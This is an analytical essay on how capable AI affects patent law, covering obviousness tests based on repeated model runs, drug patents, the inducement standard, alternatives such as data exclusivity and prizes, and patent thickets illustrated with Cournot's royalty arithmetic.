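*In re Sponnoble* (1969) shows how a prompt can give the invention away. The case concerned a vial in which a rubber plug separated a dry medicine from a liquid. Water kept getting into the medicine, and everyone thought it was leaking around the plug. The inventor realised that it was passing through the rubber, and switched to a rubber that kept it out. The court held that discovering the source of a problem can be a patentable invention even if the remedy is then obvious. A model asked which rubber is least permeable to water would name the right one at once, but if asked only why the medicine was getting wet, it might repeat the accepted explanation. The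 European rule that the statement of the problem must not hint at the solution would be sensible for prompts too, though people could still dispute what counts as a hint.

Suppose the two sides agree on a fair prompt, and the model gives the claimed solution in 1% of independent runs. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − 0.99^*n*. The table compares this with a solution that turns up in 0.1% of runs.

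| Number of runs | Chance of at least one hit (1% per run) | Chance of at least one hit (0.1% per run) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

Abbott would have a standard machine try to reproduce the invention, and would treat success without undue experimentation as evidence that the invention was obvious. Ni objects that nobody can say how many attempts to allow. The table shows how much the result depends on that number. If each run has a 1% chance of finding the invention, an expert who ran the model ten times would probably testify that AI could not find it, while an expert who ran it a hundred times would probably testify that it could. Judges usually limit the skilled person to an ordinary amount of effort, but that may not settle how many runs to allow, because a hundred runs may cost only a few dollars more than ten.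 A failed test is also weak evidence that AI could not find the invention, since at a 1% chance per run, a hundred runs all fail 37% of the time.

These figures depend on someone recognising the right answer when it appears. If the candidates are pieces of software and a test takes a second, the worker can try them all. If the candidates are molecules that each cost $20,000 to make and test, and nothing indicates which is best, a laboratory that can afford ten tests has about a 10% chance of testing the right one. Generating thousands more on the computer does not improve those odds. So *n* should be the number of candidates an ordinary worker could check, which may be far smaller than the number a model could generate. If the model can also rank its suggestions so reliably that the right one is nearly always in the top ten, ten tests are enough and the invention starts to look obvious again.

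On this view, a correct answer among thousands should count toward obviousness only if an ordinary worker could have picked it out. That fits *KSR*, which refers to a finite number of predictable solutions, and the warning in *Kubin* about throwing darts at a board of possibilities. Two patent attorneys, Susan Tull and Paula Miller, have argued that AI could make an invention obvious even when there are more possible solutions than a human could work through. They are right when the solutions are cheap to test, but when testing is expensive, a skilled person with a model has more things to try and not much more reason to expect any one of them to work.

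In the protein experiment at Ginkgo, GPT-5 suggested adenosine in a ranked list of about twenty ingredients, short enough to buy and test. If an ordinary laboratory had such a model at the time, a claim to adenosine looks close to obvious. A claim to the cheapest recipe looks less obvious, because it was one of about 36,000 and few laboratories could have checked so many.

### Could any invention still qualify?

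Abbott's title describes a future in which machines do most of the inventing. He did not claim in 2019 that it had arrived, and Perritt doubts that it will. Perritt associates methodical experiment with Thomas Edison and sudden insight with Nikola Tesla. He argues that AI models can predict the results of known combinations and experiment endlessly, but cannot have an insight outside the patterns in their training data. In his view, inventions that come from such insights would remain patentable, and patent lawyers should learn to write their claims around them.

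The law makes it awkward to distinguish inventions by how they were made. In 1941 the Supreme Court suggested that a patentable invention must reveal a "flash of creative genius", and in 1952 Congress ended that idea by providing that the way an invention was made cannot count against it. Perritt predicts that inventions born of such a flash will survive, though he does not ask judges to require one. But a judge sees a claim and earlier documents, and the claim reads the same whether the idea came suddenly or took four hundred experiments.

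It is also getting harder to say what models cannot do. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Mowshowitz reported in November 2026 doesn't look like a routine combination of known parts, although a mathematician worked on it with Claude and the problem was already famous. In Epoch AI's machine learning test, two models fell far short of a technique that human researchers had devised, which gives more support to Perritt's view.

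Some inventions depend on facts nobody has measured, and this is a surer limit on step 6. The prior art may not show whether a new compound damages the liver, and a model can only estimate that until someone doses an animal or a person. How much this protects an inventor depends on how accurate the estimates are, which drug companies already have to think about.

### The case of a new drug

Drug companies usually patent a molecule before they test it in animals or people. According to industry figures cited by Ni, developing a medicine takes ten to fifteen years and costs $2.6 billion on average, including the cost of failures, and 12% of the drugs that enter clinical trials win approval. Other estimates of the cost run from $314 million to $4.46 billion. Whether the molecule counts as obvious therefore affects whether anyone will pay for its development, most of which comes after the patent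 filing.

When a challenger says that a new molecule was obvious, American judges have usually asked whether a chemist would have chosen a particular known compound as a starting point and had a reason to change it in just this way. In *Takeda v. Alphapharm* (2007), over a diabetes drug, Takeda won because chemists would not have started from the compound that its challenger proposed. Software that generates molecules directly from a description of the target may not start from any known compound, so a challenger would probably have to argue instead that an ordinary team would have run the software and tested its best suggestions. The skilled person in drug cases is already often a team. In one dispute over a multiple sclerosis drug, the judge defined it as a specialist in neurology together with a pharmacologist experienced in drug development. Adding a computational chemist with a model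 would be a fairly small change.

Most writers worry that capable AI will set the bar for obviousness too high. Ni thinks the bar could end up either too high or too low. Public models are prior art, but a company's confidential data and the models it trains on them are not. Suppose a firm trains a model on twenty years of its own unpublished experiments, and the model ranks one molecule first out of 10,000, while a public model ranks it 6,000th. The skilled person has only the public model, so the molecule looks surprising and earns a patent. Yet any large competitor with similar records might have found it in a week. The patent would then reward the firm for having the data, even though the molecule was easy to find with them.

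A judge might also make the opposite error and credit the skilled person with a better model than any the field had. Under *KSR* the skilled person has ordinary creativity and can adapt public models to new purposes, and small changes to a model's settings or training data can greatly alter how well it works. Even a fixed model given the same instructions twice may suggest different molecules, which makes it hard for experts to agree on what it could do.

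Applicants have traditionally used the outside evidence that *Graham* allowed to show that a drug was not obvious, and Ni reviews how much of that evidence is still useful. Commercial success comes years after the examiner has to decide. A long-felt need is weaker evidence if it went unmet only until AI arrived and several companies then met it at once. The law professor Mark Lemley has made this point about any outside shock that suddenly lets everyone do what nobody could do before. Unexpected results remain the most useful evidence, especially a new kind of property. A painkiller that turns out not to be addictive, as in *In re May* (1978), is a better candidate for a patent than one that is merely stronger than chemists expected. Lemley would limit this evidence too, because he thinks a surprising benefit should not make a molecule patentable if chemists already had good reason to make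 it and expected it to work.

A company may also have a good claim if its drug acts on a biological target that nobody had connected with the disease. As with the leaking vial, finding the cause is part of the invention. A challenger would have to show that public models would have identified the target as well as the molecule.

A laboratory can cheaply measure how tightly thousands of molecules bind to a protein, but learning whether one is safe in people takes years of trials. AI therefore does more to make a potent molecule obvious than to make a safe medicine obvious. Because the patent is usually on the molecule, a company could lose protection even though the drug's safety was not obvious. Quinn (2026), in *The Patent Disclosure Trap*, warns that AI could weaken the economic foundation of drug discovery. Whether a higher bar for obviousness would do so depends on how much companies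 need patent protection to fund the trials.

Ni proposes eventually abandoning the obviousness test for drugs found with AI. A company would disclose its model and training data in confidence to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA would assess the drug when the company asked permission to begin human trials, and the patent office would then decide whether it had "inventive commercial viability". The FDA has better information than a patent examiner, because companies tell it as much as they can and the patent office as little as they can. But permission to begin trials is a weak sign that a drug will reach the market, given that 12% figure. The patent office would also still need something to compare the molecule with to decide whether it was inventive. Ni suggests similar compounds in the FDA's records, but some of these are confidential, so no skilled person could have seen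 them.

### Using AI to measure obviousness

Oppenheimer wants AI to help decide whether an invention was obvious. His main concern is hindsight, because examiners make that decision just after reading the applicant's clear instructions for making the invention. He compares this to a judge telling jurors to disregard something they have heard, which studies suggest jurors, and even judges, do badly. An AI system would not need to see the application. He would have the patent office build one and let applicants try it before they file. Decisions took an average of 26.3 months in September 2024, well after the office publishes most applications, so many inventors give up a trade secret before they know whether they will get a patent.

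Oppenheimer tested the idea on *Graham* itself. He gave an AI model called ITUS the prior art as the courts had described it, the text of the patent application and a summary of the legal rules, and asked whether the invention was obvious. The model "leaned to" obvious, the conclusion the Supreme Court had reached. Oppenheimer anticipates the objection that a model given the Court's facts and rules will reach the Court's result, and says he wants exactly that predictability.

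However, the experiment is too easy to show much. The courts had already picked out the relevant documents. The prompt included the rule that a claim is obvious if it simply arranges old elements that do what they always did, and that rule comes close to deciding the case. The Supreme Court's opinion is among the best known in patent law, so it was very probably in the training data. Oppenheimer also included the application, which his method was supposed to leave out. That was hard to avoid, since nobody can judge whether a claim is obvious without seeing it. A system that never sees the claim can only attempt the problem from scratch, as in Abbott's reproduction test, and someone must then compare its answers with the invention.

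Training data cause trouble for either method. Once an invention has been published, sold or discussed in journals, a model trained afterwards may give the claimed solution because its training data contained it, and the output can look just like fresh reasoning. Oppenheimer would exclude later documents from what the system receives, or instruct it to ignore them, but neither step removes what the model learned in training. Perritt's appendix includes an extreme example, in which Claude assesses whether William Shockley's transistor designs were obvious. Descriptions of transistors must appear throughout Claude's training data, and no 2020s model could provide a fair test of 1940s knowledge.

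A better test would use a model whose training ended before the filing date, with a search tool for anything published between the two dates. Raina Haque, Simone Rose and Nick DeSetto have proposed something close to this, suggesting that the patent office could keep its own generative models, indexed by month or even by day, to represent what a skilled person would have had available. The parties would also need to agree on the prompt, the number of runs and the method of checking candidates before anyone saw a result, or each side would bring the experiment that suited it. Someone would also have to test the procedure on inventions whose status nobody disputes to measure its error rate, which Oppenheimer's single case cannot show. Even then, the output would be a frequency, such as three hits in 200 runs, and a judge would have to decide whether that was enough to make the invention obvious.

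### The patent office asks, and others say leave it alone

In April 2024 the patent office asked the public many of these questions in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It asked whether the "person" in the test must be human, how to determine which AI tools were in common use, and how a tool's partly random output affects whether there is a reasonable expectation of success. It also asked how to treat models trained on information newer than the filing date, and whether AI-written documents should count as prior art. That last question has more to do with the volume of machine output.

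Another question concerned the duty to teach others how to make the invention, since a more capable skilled person needs less teaching. If ordinary researchers had a model that could reliably design the antibodies that Amgen left others to find, a future applicant in Amgen's position might win the argument that Amgen lost in the Supreme Court. Equipping the skilled person with AI would therefore make some patents harder to get and might make others broader.

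People had disagreed widely in earlier consultations. AUTM, which represents university technology managers, said in 2023 that the use of AI should not make an invention more likely to be considered obvious. Groups that included carmakers and technology companies wanted the office to treat an AI's contribution as obvious, either automatically or unless the applicant proved otherwise. Either version would conflict with the rule that how someone made an invention doesn't matter. It would also mostly affect applicants who volunteered that they had used AI, because the office said in May 2024 that it would not generally require people to disclose this.

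The office followed its request with a public listening session on AI, prior art and the skilled person. It has since replaced its inventorship guidance, but Ni, who draws on the comments two years after the request, reports no resulting guidance on the skilled person. Examiners' tools have changed more visibly. Under a pilot programme that began in October 2025, the office runs an AI search on some new applications and sends the applicant a ranked list of up to ten relevant documents before an examiner starts work. The search helps the examiner find the prior art that the skilled person is presumed to know, but has no bearing on what that person could do with it.

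Some scholars think the test needs no new guidance. Connor Romm argues that it is enough to count the available tools as part of the prior art and assume that the skilled person has the good sense to use them. Maurice Schellekens expects the bar to rise automatically as better AI enters the normal toolkit. The history of gene patents supports them. In 1995 the Federal Circuit held, in *In re Deuel*, that knowing part of a protein's structure and a general method of finding genes did not make the protein's gene obvious. A similar claim failed in 2009, in *Kubin*, partly because *KSR* had changed the law and partly because finding the gene had become routine. Congress did not have to amend the statute, and drug companies continued to get patents on other things.

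Ni replies that flexibility doesn't help a judge who cannot tell what an ordinary model would have done. But judges have always had that difficulty with ordinary people, and they settle it by listening to experts. The better objection is that companies update and withdraw AI models within months, whereas gene-finding methods were in textbooks, worked much the same way in every laboratory, and could be repeated by an expert years later. An expert testifying in the 2030s may be unable to run the model that an ordinary chemist used in 2026, unless the patent office or somebody else has kept a copy.

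## Do inventions that are cheap to find still need patents?

Judges decide whether an invention was obvious by considering what a skilled person could have done. Economists consider what it cost to make. If someone would have made the invention without a patent, granting one raises prices and gives the public nothing in return. The two tests can give different answers. An invention may be beyond any skilled person and still need no patent, because an unusually good model found it for a few hundred dollars. Another may be easy to think of but so expensive to test that nobody will develop it without protection.

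### Cheap ideas and windfalls

De Rassenfosse (2026), an economist at the Swiss technical university EPFL, argues in *Patents after the Invention Machine* that the dispute over machine inventors has distracted people from a larger problem. AI greatly reduces the cost of producing each additional candidate invention, so patents may become "distortionary windfalls", meaning broad rights over things that would have appeared without them. He thinks society should first decide whether to reward AI-made inventions with patents at all. He also wants the law to preserve incentives in industries such as drugs and biotechnology, where turning an idea into a product remains very expensive.

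Suppose a company can earn $8 million from an invention without a patent, because it reaches the market first and rivals need time to copy it.

| Case | Cost of finding | Cost of validation | Total cost | Earnings without a patent | Does it need a patent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 2 | 12 | 8 | Yes |
| With AI | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 8 | No |
| With AI, for a drug | 0.5 | 100 | 100.5 | 8 | Yes |

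Suppose an invention costs 10 to find and 2 to develop, and earns 8 without a patent or 20 with one. Without a patent the company would lose 4, so it doesn't start. If AI cuts the cost of finding to 0.5, the company makes a profit of 5.5 without a patent and 17.5 with one. The extra 12 comes from buyers, who would have had the invention anyway. A drug may be just as cheap to find, but no company will spend 100 on trials to earn 8 without a patent. Most drugs also fail. If each attempt costs 100 and 12% succeed, which is the industry's approval rate for drugs entering trials, each successful drug has to earn more than 830 to cover the cost of all the attempts.

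The weakest figure in the table is the 8 for unprotected earnings, because rivals have AI too. If they can copy the product or design around it in weeks, the company's head start is worth less. If unprotected earnings fell to 1.5, validation alone would cost more than that, and the invention would need protection even if finding it were free. Wang (2025) compares American and European law in *Patentability of Synthetic Creativity* and concludes that a country could justify either granting or refusing patents on inventions that owe much to AI. The case for refusing them is that using AI may give a company enough of a lead without a patent, and that patents on AI's output could create artificial scarcity. In favor of granting them, Wang points out that inventing with AI is not cheap.

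Part of that expense is building the machine. In *AI-Generated Inventions* (2023), the economists de Rassenfosse and Jaffe and the law professor Wasserman ask whether anyone would build an "invention machine" whose output nobody could patent. The answer depends on how many inventions it produces. Suppose a company spends 1,000 on a system that finds inventions like the one in the middle row. If the system yields between 58 and 181 of them, the company recovers its money only by patenting them. If it yields 182 or more, the company recovers the 1,000 without patents, at a profit of 5.5 per invention. Patents are then pure windfall, which grows with the number of inventions. A company that rents a general-purpose model doesn't face this problem, since the subscription price already includes a share of what the developer spent.

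### The inducement standard

The windfall argument is much older than AI. In *Graham v. John Deere*, the Supreme Court described the non-obviousness requirement as a way to weed out inventions that need no patent and protect only those that "would not be disclosed or devised but for the inducement of a patent". In *The Inducement Standard of Patentability*, Abramowicz and Duffy (2011) argue that this standard should guide the whole doctrine. If patent offices could apply it perfectly, the usual complaint that patents deprive people of cheaper products would no longer hold, because without the patent there would have been no product, or only one protected by secrecy.

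Courts often quote the sentence but seldom use it. Judge Richard Posner used it in *Roberts v. Sears* (1983), a dispute over a quick-release wrench, as part of his basis for holding the patent invalid, but the full appeals court vacated the opinion. In 2003 the Federal Trade Commission, the American competition agency, reported that many economists and law professors thought the inducement standard was right in theory but impossible to administer, because nobody knows what would have happened without the patent. Edmund Kitch, who compared patents to mineral claims, called non-obviousness an "awkward" tool for the job.

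Abramowicz and Duffy reply that the skilled person is already a legal fiction. Judges in accident cases use economics to decide what a "reasonable person" would have done, and patent judges could do the same with the skilled person. A reviewer on the patent law blog Written Description (2011) admired the idea but thought it probably stretched the words of *Graham*.

They also found a gap in the Court's sentence, which sets no date. Almost every invention would be discovered eventually, so the useful comparison is between when it appears with a patent and when it would have appeared without one. Suppose a company files for a patent in 2027 on something that would otherwise have appeared in 2037. The public gets the invention ten years early, then pays higher prices for another ten, until the patent expires in 2047. If a rival using the same AI model would have found it in 2028, the public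 gets it one year early and pays higher prices for nineteen. More precisely, then, the case against patents on cheap ideas is that as capable models spread, patents bring most inventions forward by less and less, while the term stays the same. For an untested drug, the date that matters is when somebody would have paid for the trials without a patent, and that might never have happened.

AI could make the standard easier to administer, because logs and invoices record how much computing a search used. However, the company would control those records and could inflate its spending on purpose. Counting a low bill against the applicant would also face an objection under the 1952 statute, which says that the way an invention was made cannot count against its patentability. Abramowicz and Duffy's reading of the law would have to overcome that objection before anyone could apply it to AI-made inventions.

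### Paying for development

The strongest case for patenting inventions that are cheap to find rests on the cost of developing them afterwards. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman assume that a machine invents by itself at no cost. Somebody still has to improve the design, test it, work out how to manufacture it in quantity and find customers. For medicines, this work includes trials for safety and effectiveness. As with the cost of inventing, a company will pay for this work only if it has some protection, because competitors can copy the finished product.

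One argument for patents is that an unpatented invention is like air, which is so plentiful that nobody can charge for it. A Swiss start-up did sell canned mountain air, but only because clean air is scarce in some cities. On this reasoning, a patent creates the scarcity that makes development worth paying for. This is close to Kitch's theory of patents as mineral claims.

De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also argue that patents help inventors sell their ideas. An inventor who tries to sell a secret has to describe it, and the buyer may then take it without paying. A patent removes that danger and also makes the invention easier to find. Deepak Hegde and Hong Luo found that companies licensed inventions sooner once the US began publishing patent applications after 18 months. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman expect these benefits to matter more with AI, because the companies that are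 good at building AI systems that invent may not know how to run factories. The benefits matter less where one company both invents and manufactures.

The argument fails for an invention that needs no development. Competing manufacturers would adopt it at once and buyers would get the whole benefit, unless the inventor kept it secret. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman accept this exception and call their overall case for patents on AI-made inventions "uneasy". They rely most on historical evidence.

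### The 28,000 government patents

Before 1980, the US government usually kept the patents on inventions it had paid for, and let any company that asked use them on the same terms. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman treat the research laboratories of that time as an early invention machine, since their ideas cost companies nothing. Companies had licensed fewer than 5% of the roughly 28,000 patents that federal agencies held, compared with 25–30% of the patents the government had let companies keep. In 1980 Congress passed the Bayh–Dole Act, which allows universities and small businesses to own inventions they make with federal money and to license them exclusively. A defence of the act published by IPWatchdog (2019) claims that federal auditors had found no new drugs developed under the old policy.

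The 5% figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Eisenberg (1996), in *Public Research and Private Development*, traced it to a count of 28,021 patents the government held at the end of the 1976 fiscal year. The Defense Department accounted for 63% of them, and it generally let contractors keep any patent they wanted, so most of the government's patents were ones its contractors had turned down. The count also missed companies that used government inventions without a formal licence. A 1968 study by the consulting firm Harbridge House called it "common knowledge" that companies could do this, but nobody had figures on how many did.

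Eisenberg offers a fairer comparison, using patents held by the Department of Health, Education and Welfare, which funded medical research. The department was more reluctant to give up its patents, so companies had not already picked out the best ones. Companies had licensed 75 of its 325 patents, or 23%, which is close to the 25–30% for patents that companies owned themselves. Government ownership may therefore have made much less difference than Congress thought. But 325 patents is a small sample, and a licence doesn't mean that a product followed.

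Recipients of federal money still give up their weaker inventions. The US Government Accountability Office's *Technology Transfer* (2026) reports that from 2020 to 2024, universities, companies and other recipients kept 56% of the inventions they reported and declined to keep 21%, most often because they saw little commercial potential. They were still considering most of the rest. Judging American research today by the declined inventions alone would also give the false impression that companies aren't interested in it.

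Eisenberg and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *Universities*, distinguish inventions that needed exclusive rights from those that did not. In the 1960s, drug companies refused to develop candidate drugs from a chemistry programme at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) because its agreements restricted their ability to get exclusive rights. Researchers would have adopted the basic methods for recombining DNA as soon as they were published, even without patents. Stanford and the University of California patented those methods and earned about $255 million from them. Niels Reimers, who designed the licensing scheme, described patents on such general techniques as a "tax" on the products that companies made with them.

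The same distinction applies to AI-made inventions. A molecule that a model suggests as a drug is like the NIH candidates. The protein recipe that GPT-5 found at Ginkgo is more like the DNA methods, because any laboratory with the ingredients could use it the next day. A patent would probably have made it less widely used.

The prostate cancer drug Xtandi gives an idea of how the costs of discovery and development compare in medicine. Researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles discovered it with public money. According to a workshop comment that NIH (2023) published, the government provided several million dollars and two companies then invested more than $900 million to bring the drug to market. The commenter was arguing against price controls and had a reason to stress the companies' share. Even if the companies invested only half that much, cutting the cost of discovery to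 zero would have saved about 1% of the total.

Xtandi can cost a patient or insurer $190,000 a year. Critics complain that the public pays twice, through taxes for the research and again through the price. Under the Bayh–Dole Act's "march-in rights", an agency can make the owner of a publicly funded invention license it to other manufacturers. GAO counted about a dozen requests to use these rights since 1980, mostly over the price of drugs and other medical products, and the agencies declined every one. NIH refused to use them for Xtandi in 2023 because patients could already obtain the drug. This record suggests that a similar safeguard would do little to prevent excessive prices if governments granted patents on AI-made drugs mainly to pay for testing.

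There are two other reasons not to apply the history directly. First, university inventions often needed the researchers' help to become products, and a share of the royalties gave them a reason to provide it. With an AI-made design, a company can question the model instead, perhaps for less money. Second, AI could make it easier to design around a patent. Suppose one company pays for trials that prove blocking a certain protein cures a disease. Its competitors can then have a model design other molecules that block the same protein but fall outside the patent. They still need to run trials, but they know the approach works. Drug companies already copy each other this way, and cheaper design would speed it up. A patent on one molecule would then protect the investment in testing less well than it did in the 1980s.

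Under its old policy, the American government paid for discoveries, refused to grant exclusive rights, and left the trials and factories to private companies. That policy therefore doesn't show what happens when governments pay for development too. If it left good inventions unused, exclusive rights or public money for trials might have solved the problem, but Congress tried only exclusive rights.

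### Faster rivals and smaller steps

Cheaper research may also change what kinds of inventions companies attempt. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) presents an economic model in which every invention combines two existing ideas, and the company chooses how far apart they are. For example, astronomers used existing algorithms to clean up the Hubble telescope's blurred first pictures, and doctors later used the same algorithms to screen for disease, which combined distant ideas. A slightly better version of last year's product combines ideas that are close together.

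A more ambitious project is less likely to succeed but more valuable if it does. A company that succeeds has a monopoly until another innovation replaces its own. If it earns a profit of *π* a year, discounts future money at a rate *r*, and has a chance *H* of being replaced each year, its monopoly is worth *π*/(*r* + *H*). With a profit of 1 and a discount rate of 5%, a monopoly expected to last twenty years (*H* = 0.05) is worth 10. If faster rivals cut that to five years (*H* = 0.2), it is worth 4.

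Distance matters to *H* because a long reach opens new territory. More rivals enter to explore it, and one of them soon replaces the company that got there first. So the company extends its reach until the extra quality it would gain no longer makes up for the lower odds of success and the quicker replacement. In the model, this happens where

*h* = *s* + (*u*/*e*) × *H*/(*r* + *H*)

Here *h* is the proportional gain in quality from reaching slightly further, and *s* is the proportional fall in the chance of success. The ratio *u*/*e* measures how strongly reaching further attracts rivals. AI makes distant combinations easier, which lowers *s* and encourages companies to reach further. It also speeds up everyone's research, which raises *H* and encourages companies to stay close to what they know.

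Under the model's main assumptions, companies reach further as AI takes over more research tasks, until it does about 80% of them, and then their reach shrinks. If distant inventions attract rivals more strongly, reach starts to shrink at about 25%. In that case, knowledge continues to grow for a while because inventions come more often, but its growth begins to slow at about 70%. If distant inventions opened up no more opportunities for rivals than nearby ones, more automation would always lengthen the reach. The result therefore depends more on that assumption than on what AI can do.

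The model also implies that companies are too cautious for the public good, because they ignore the benefits that later inventors and their customers get from a bold discovery. This holds as long as a single discovery adds less than about 172% to the stock of knowledge, as almost any real one would.

Ambitious projects may need more protection as rivals get faster, which is a reason to hesitate before weakening patents on cheap inventions. The paper suggests that stronger and longer protection may encourage radical work, but its model has no patents. In the model, a monopoly ends when someone makes a better product, so a longer term would not help a company that has already been replaced. To help, a patent would have to block the better product or give the first company a share of the profits from it, and either would discourage the next inventor. The model also leaves out validation costs,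 and its numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not estimated from data.

Evidence on how AI affects the direction of research is mixed. Bazzichi and colleagues cite a study by Hao and others of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025, which found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. But Hill and Stein found that after the release of AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, basic research on proteins whose structure was previously unknown increased relative to research on other proteins. Both studies concern academic science, where researchers rarely have a monopoly to lose, so neither tests the threat of replacement.

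### What could take the place of a patent?

If patents pay too much for cheap ideas but are still useful for funding expensive tests, governments could pay for ideas and tests separately. The main proposals differ in who would pay.

| Proposal | Who pays | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter or narrower patents | Buyers, for fewer years or on fewer products | Buyers and competing manufacturers |
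| A special right for AI-made inventions | Buyers of those inventions | Companies that own or use capable AI |
| Regulatory data exclusivity | Patients and insurers | Companies that run clinical trials |
| Patent buyouts and prizes | Taxpayers | Successful inventors, and buyers who get competitive prices |
| Public funding of validation | Taxpayers | Patients and makers of unpatented drugs |

**Shorter or narrower patents.** The simplest change would be a shorter term for everyone, but it would hurt drug companies most, because their patents already run during the trials. It would also breach TRIPS, the world trade agreement that requires a term of at least 20 years from filing. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman suggest a voluntary version. The patent office would certify an invention machine once its owner had shown that it reliably produced new and non-obvious inventions. The office would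 grant patents on the machine's output quickly, in exchange for a shorter term or a duty to license everyone on fair terms. Owners could still choose ordinary examination for any invention, and presumably would for their most valuable ones, so the largest windfalls would survive. A patent could instead cover only the use that the applicant had tested, but that would work badly for medicines, since a doctor can prescribe a competitor's identical pill for the protected use.

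In a 2022 comment in *Nature*, the law professor Alexandra George and the computer scientist Toby Walsh proposed a separate form of protection for AI inventions, called "AI-IP". They feared that investors would stop funding useful research with AI if the results had no protection. The main difficulty is deciding which inventions belong in the category. When the American patent office gave business-method patents a second review in 2000, applicants reworded their applications to avoid it. Applicants would also reword their applications to avoid AI-IP if it were weaker than a patent, and would exaggerate what the AI had done if it were stronger. De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman also expect industries to lobby for special treatment. They see no reason why a company choosing between hiring pharmacologists and buying an AI system should have to consider which would bring better legal protection.

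**Regulatory data exclusivity.** Drug regulators already reward testing directly. For a set period, the FDA will not let a competitor rely on the original company's trial data to get a copy approved. The period is five years for a new chemical drug and twelve for a biological one, such as an antibody. This protection doesn't depend on who conceived the drug or whether it was obvious, so it would survive every legal problem that AI causes for patents. In the worked example, it rewards the 100 spent on testing and ignores the 0.5 spent on discovery. But it exists only where a regulator requires trials, so it doesn't protect a new battery material that is expensive to scale up. The periods also bear little relation to cost. A chemical drug that took twelve years to test gets the same five years as one that took six. Longer periods would help, but patients would wait longer for cheaper copies.

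De Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman suggest something more radical for a future in which AI has made every useful compound known. Governments could auction the exclusive right to test and sell each one, as they auction radio frequencies, so that the public gets part of the drug's value at the start. The three say they have not analysed the idea closely. One problem is that a company with a successful drug could buy the rights to compounds likely to compete with it and leave them untested, unless the terms of sale required trials.

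In 1998 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that governments buy patents and let anyone use the inventions. The government would hold an auction among private companies, then pay the inventor somewhat more than the bids implied the patent was worth. It would occasionally sell a patent to the highest bidder, to give companies a reason to bid honestly. People who buy the resulting products would pay competitive prices, but taxpayers would fund the inventor's windfall. An invention would sell for the same price as an equally valuable one that cost 20 times as much to find, because bids depend on the patent's value. Buyouts therefore do more good for drugs that have already passed their trials than for inventions that are cheap to find.

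A prize can be smaller than the value of a patent, and the sponsor can withhold it until someone has validated the result. But the sponsor has to know in advance what it wants, and inventors have to trust it to pay. John Harrison, whose clock solved the longitude problem, was 80 when he received his last large payment from Parliament in 1773. Cheap AI also makes it harder to decide how large a prize should be. A sum that would attract a team of experts for five years may now go to whoever runs the best model first, and the sponsor would then overpay, just as a patent system would.

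**Public funding of validation.** Governments could also pay for trials and publish the results, as already happens with medicines that nobody can patent. In 2020 RECOVERY, a publicly funded British trial, found that dexamethasone, a steroid that had been on sale for decades, cut deaths among Covid patients on ventilators by about a third. Hospitals could start using it immediately, at a few pounds a patient. No company had a commercial reason to run that trial, and the same would be true of a molecule that an AI model had already made public. Public funding would fill the gap left by American policy before 1980. It would also be expensive, since taxpayers would bear the cost of the failures, which drug companies now recover from the price of their successes. And officials would have to choose which candidates to test from a list that AI is making much longer.

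## Does cheap invention produce more overlapping patents?

An unnecessary patent makes an invention more expensive. The added cost is greater when a product uses many patented inventions with different owners, because its maker needs permission from every owner and has to pay each one. Economists showed long before AI how this can leave everyone worse off, including the patent owners. AI could add a great many patents by making inventions and patent applications cheaper. The filing figures for 2025 don't show that yet, apart from a surge in filings by amateur inventors in Australia and one very unusual month in Japan.

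### The arithmetic of too many owners

In 2001 the economist Carl Shapiro described a patent thicket as "a dense web of overlapping intellectual property rights" that a company has to cut through to sell a new technology. The company needs permission from each of many patent owners to make one product. Shapiro was thinking of industries such as semiconductors, where one chip may use thousands of patented inventions. He also warned that a company may learn of a patent only after it has built its factory, when changing the design is expensive and the owner can demand far more than the company would have paid at the start.

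The law professors Michael Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg had made a related argument about medical research in 1998. They described an "anticommons", in which so many people can keep each other out of a resource that hardly anyone uses it. This is the reverse of a commons, such as a shared pasture that is overgrazed because nobody can keep the others out. Heller had seen an anticommons in post-communist Moscow, where shops stood empty while traders did good business from kiosks on the pavement outside. Several public bodies held rights over each shop, and any of them could prevent its use. Heller and Eisenberg feared that patents on separate gene fragments would do the same to drug research. They worried that nobody would start the research, whereas Shapiro worried mostly that products would cost too much.

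The French economist Augustin Cournot had worked out the underlying arithmetic in 1838, for a copper monopolist and a zinc monopolist who both sold to makers of brass. Suppose *n* owners each hold a patent that a product needs. Buyers' demand is *Q* = 1 − *P*, where *P* is the price and *Q* the quantity sold, on a scale where nobody buys at a price of 1. Production costs nothing, and competing manufacturers pass the royalties on to buyers, so *P* is the sum of the royalties. Each owner sets a royalty *r* without consulting the others. If the others' royalties add up to *R*, the owner earns

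*r* × (1 − *R* − *r*)

which is highest when *r* = (1 − *R*)/2. All the owners face the same choice, so *R* = (*n* − 1)*r*, and solving for *r* gives 1/(*n* + 1). The total price is therefore *n*/(*n* + 1), the output is 1/(*n* + 1), and the owners' joint profit is *n*/(*n* + 1)².

| Number of owners | Price | Output | Joint profit | Profit per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
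| 4 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

With nine owners, buyers pay a price per unit 80% higher than a single monopolist would charge and get a fifth as much. Together, the owners earn 64% less than the monopolist would. This happens because an owner who raises a royalty keeps the whole increase, while the other eight bear part of the loss from lower sales.

The nine could earn more by forming a patent pool, which would sell one licence at 0.50 and split the 0.25 it earned, giving each owner almost 0.028. The American government pushed aircraft manufacturers into a pool in 1917, when it needed planes for the war and the Wright and Curtiss companies were blocking each other. Pools rarely form so easily. If eight owners join and one stays out, the market behaves as if it had two owners, so the price is 0.67 and each side earns 0.11. The outsider gets four times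 its share of a complete pool, while the eight members get 0.014 each, so every owner would rather be the one outside.

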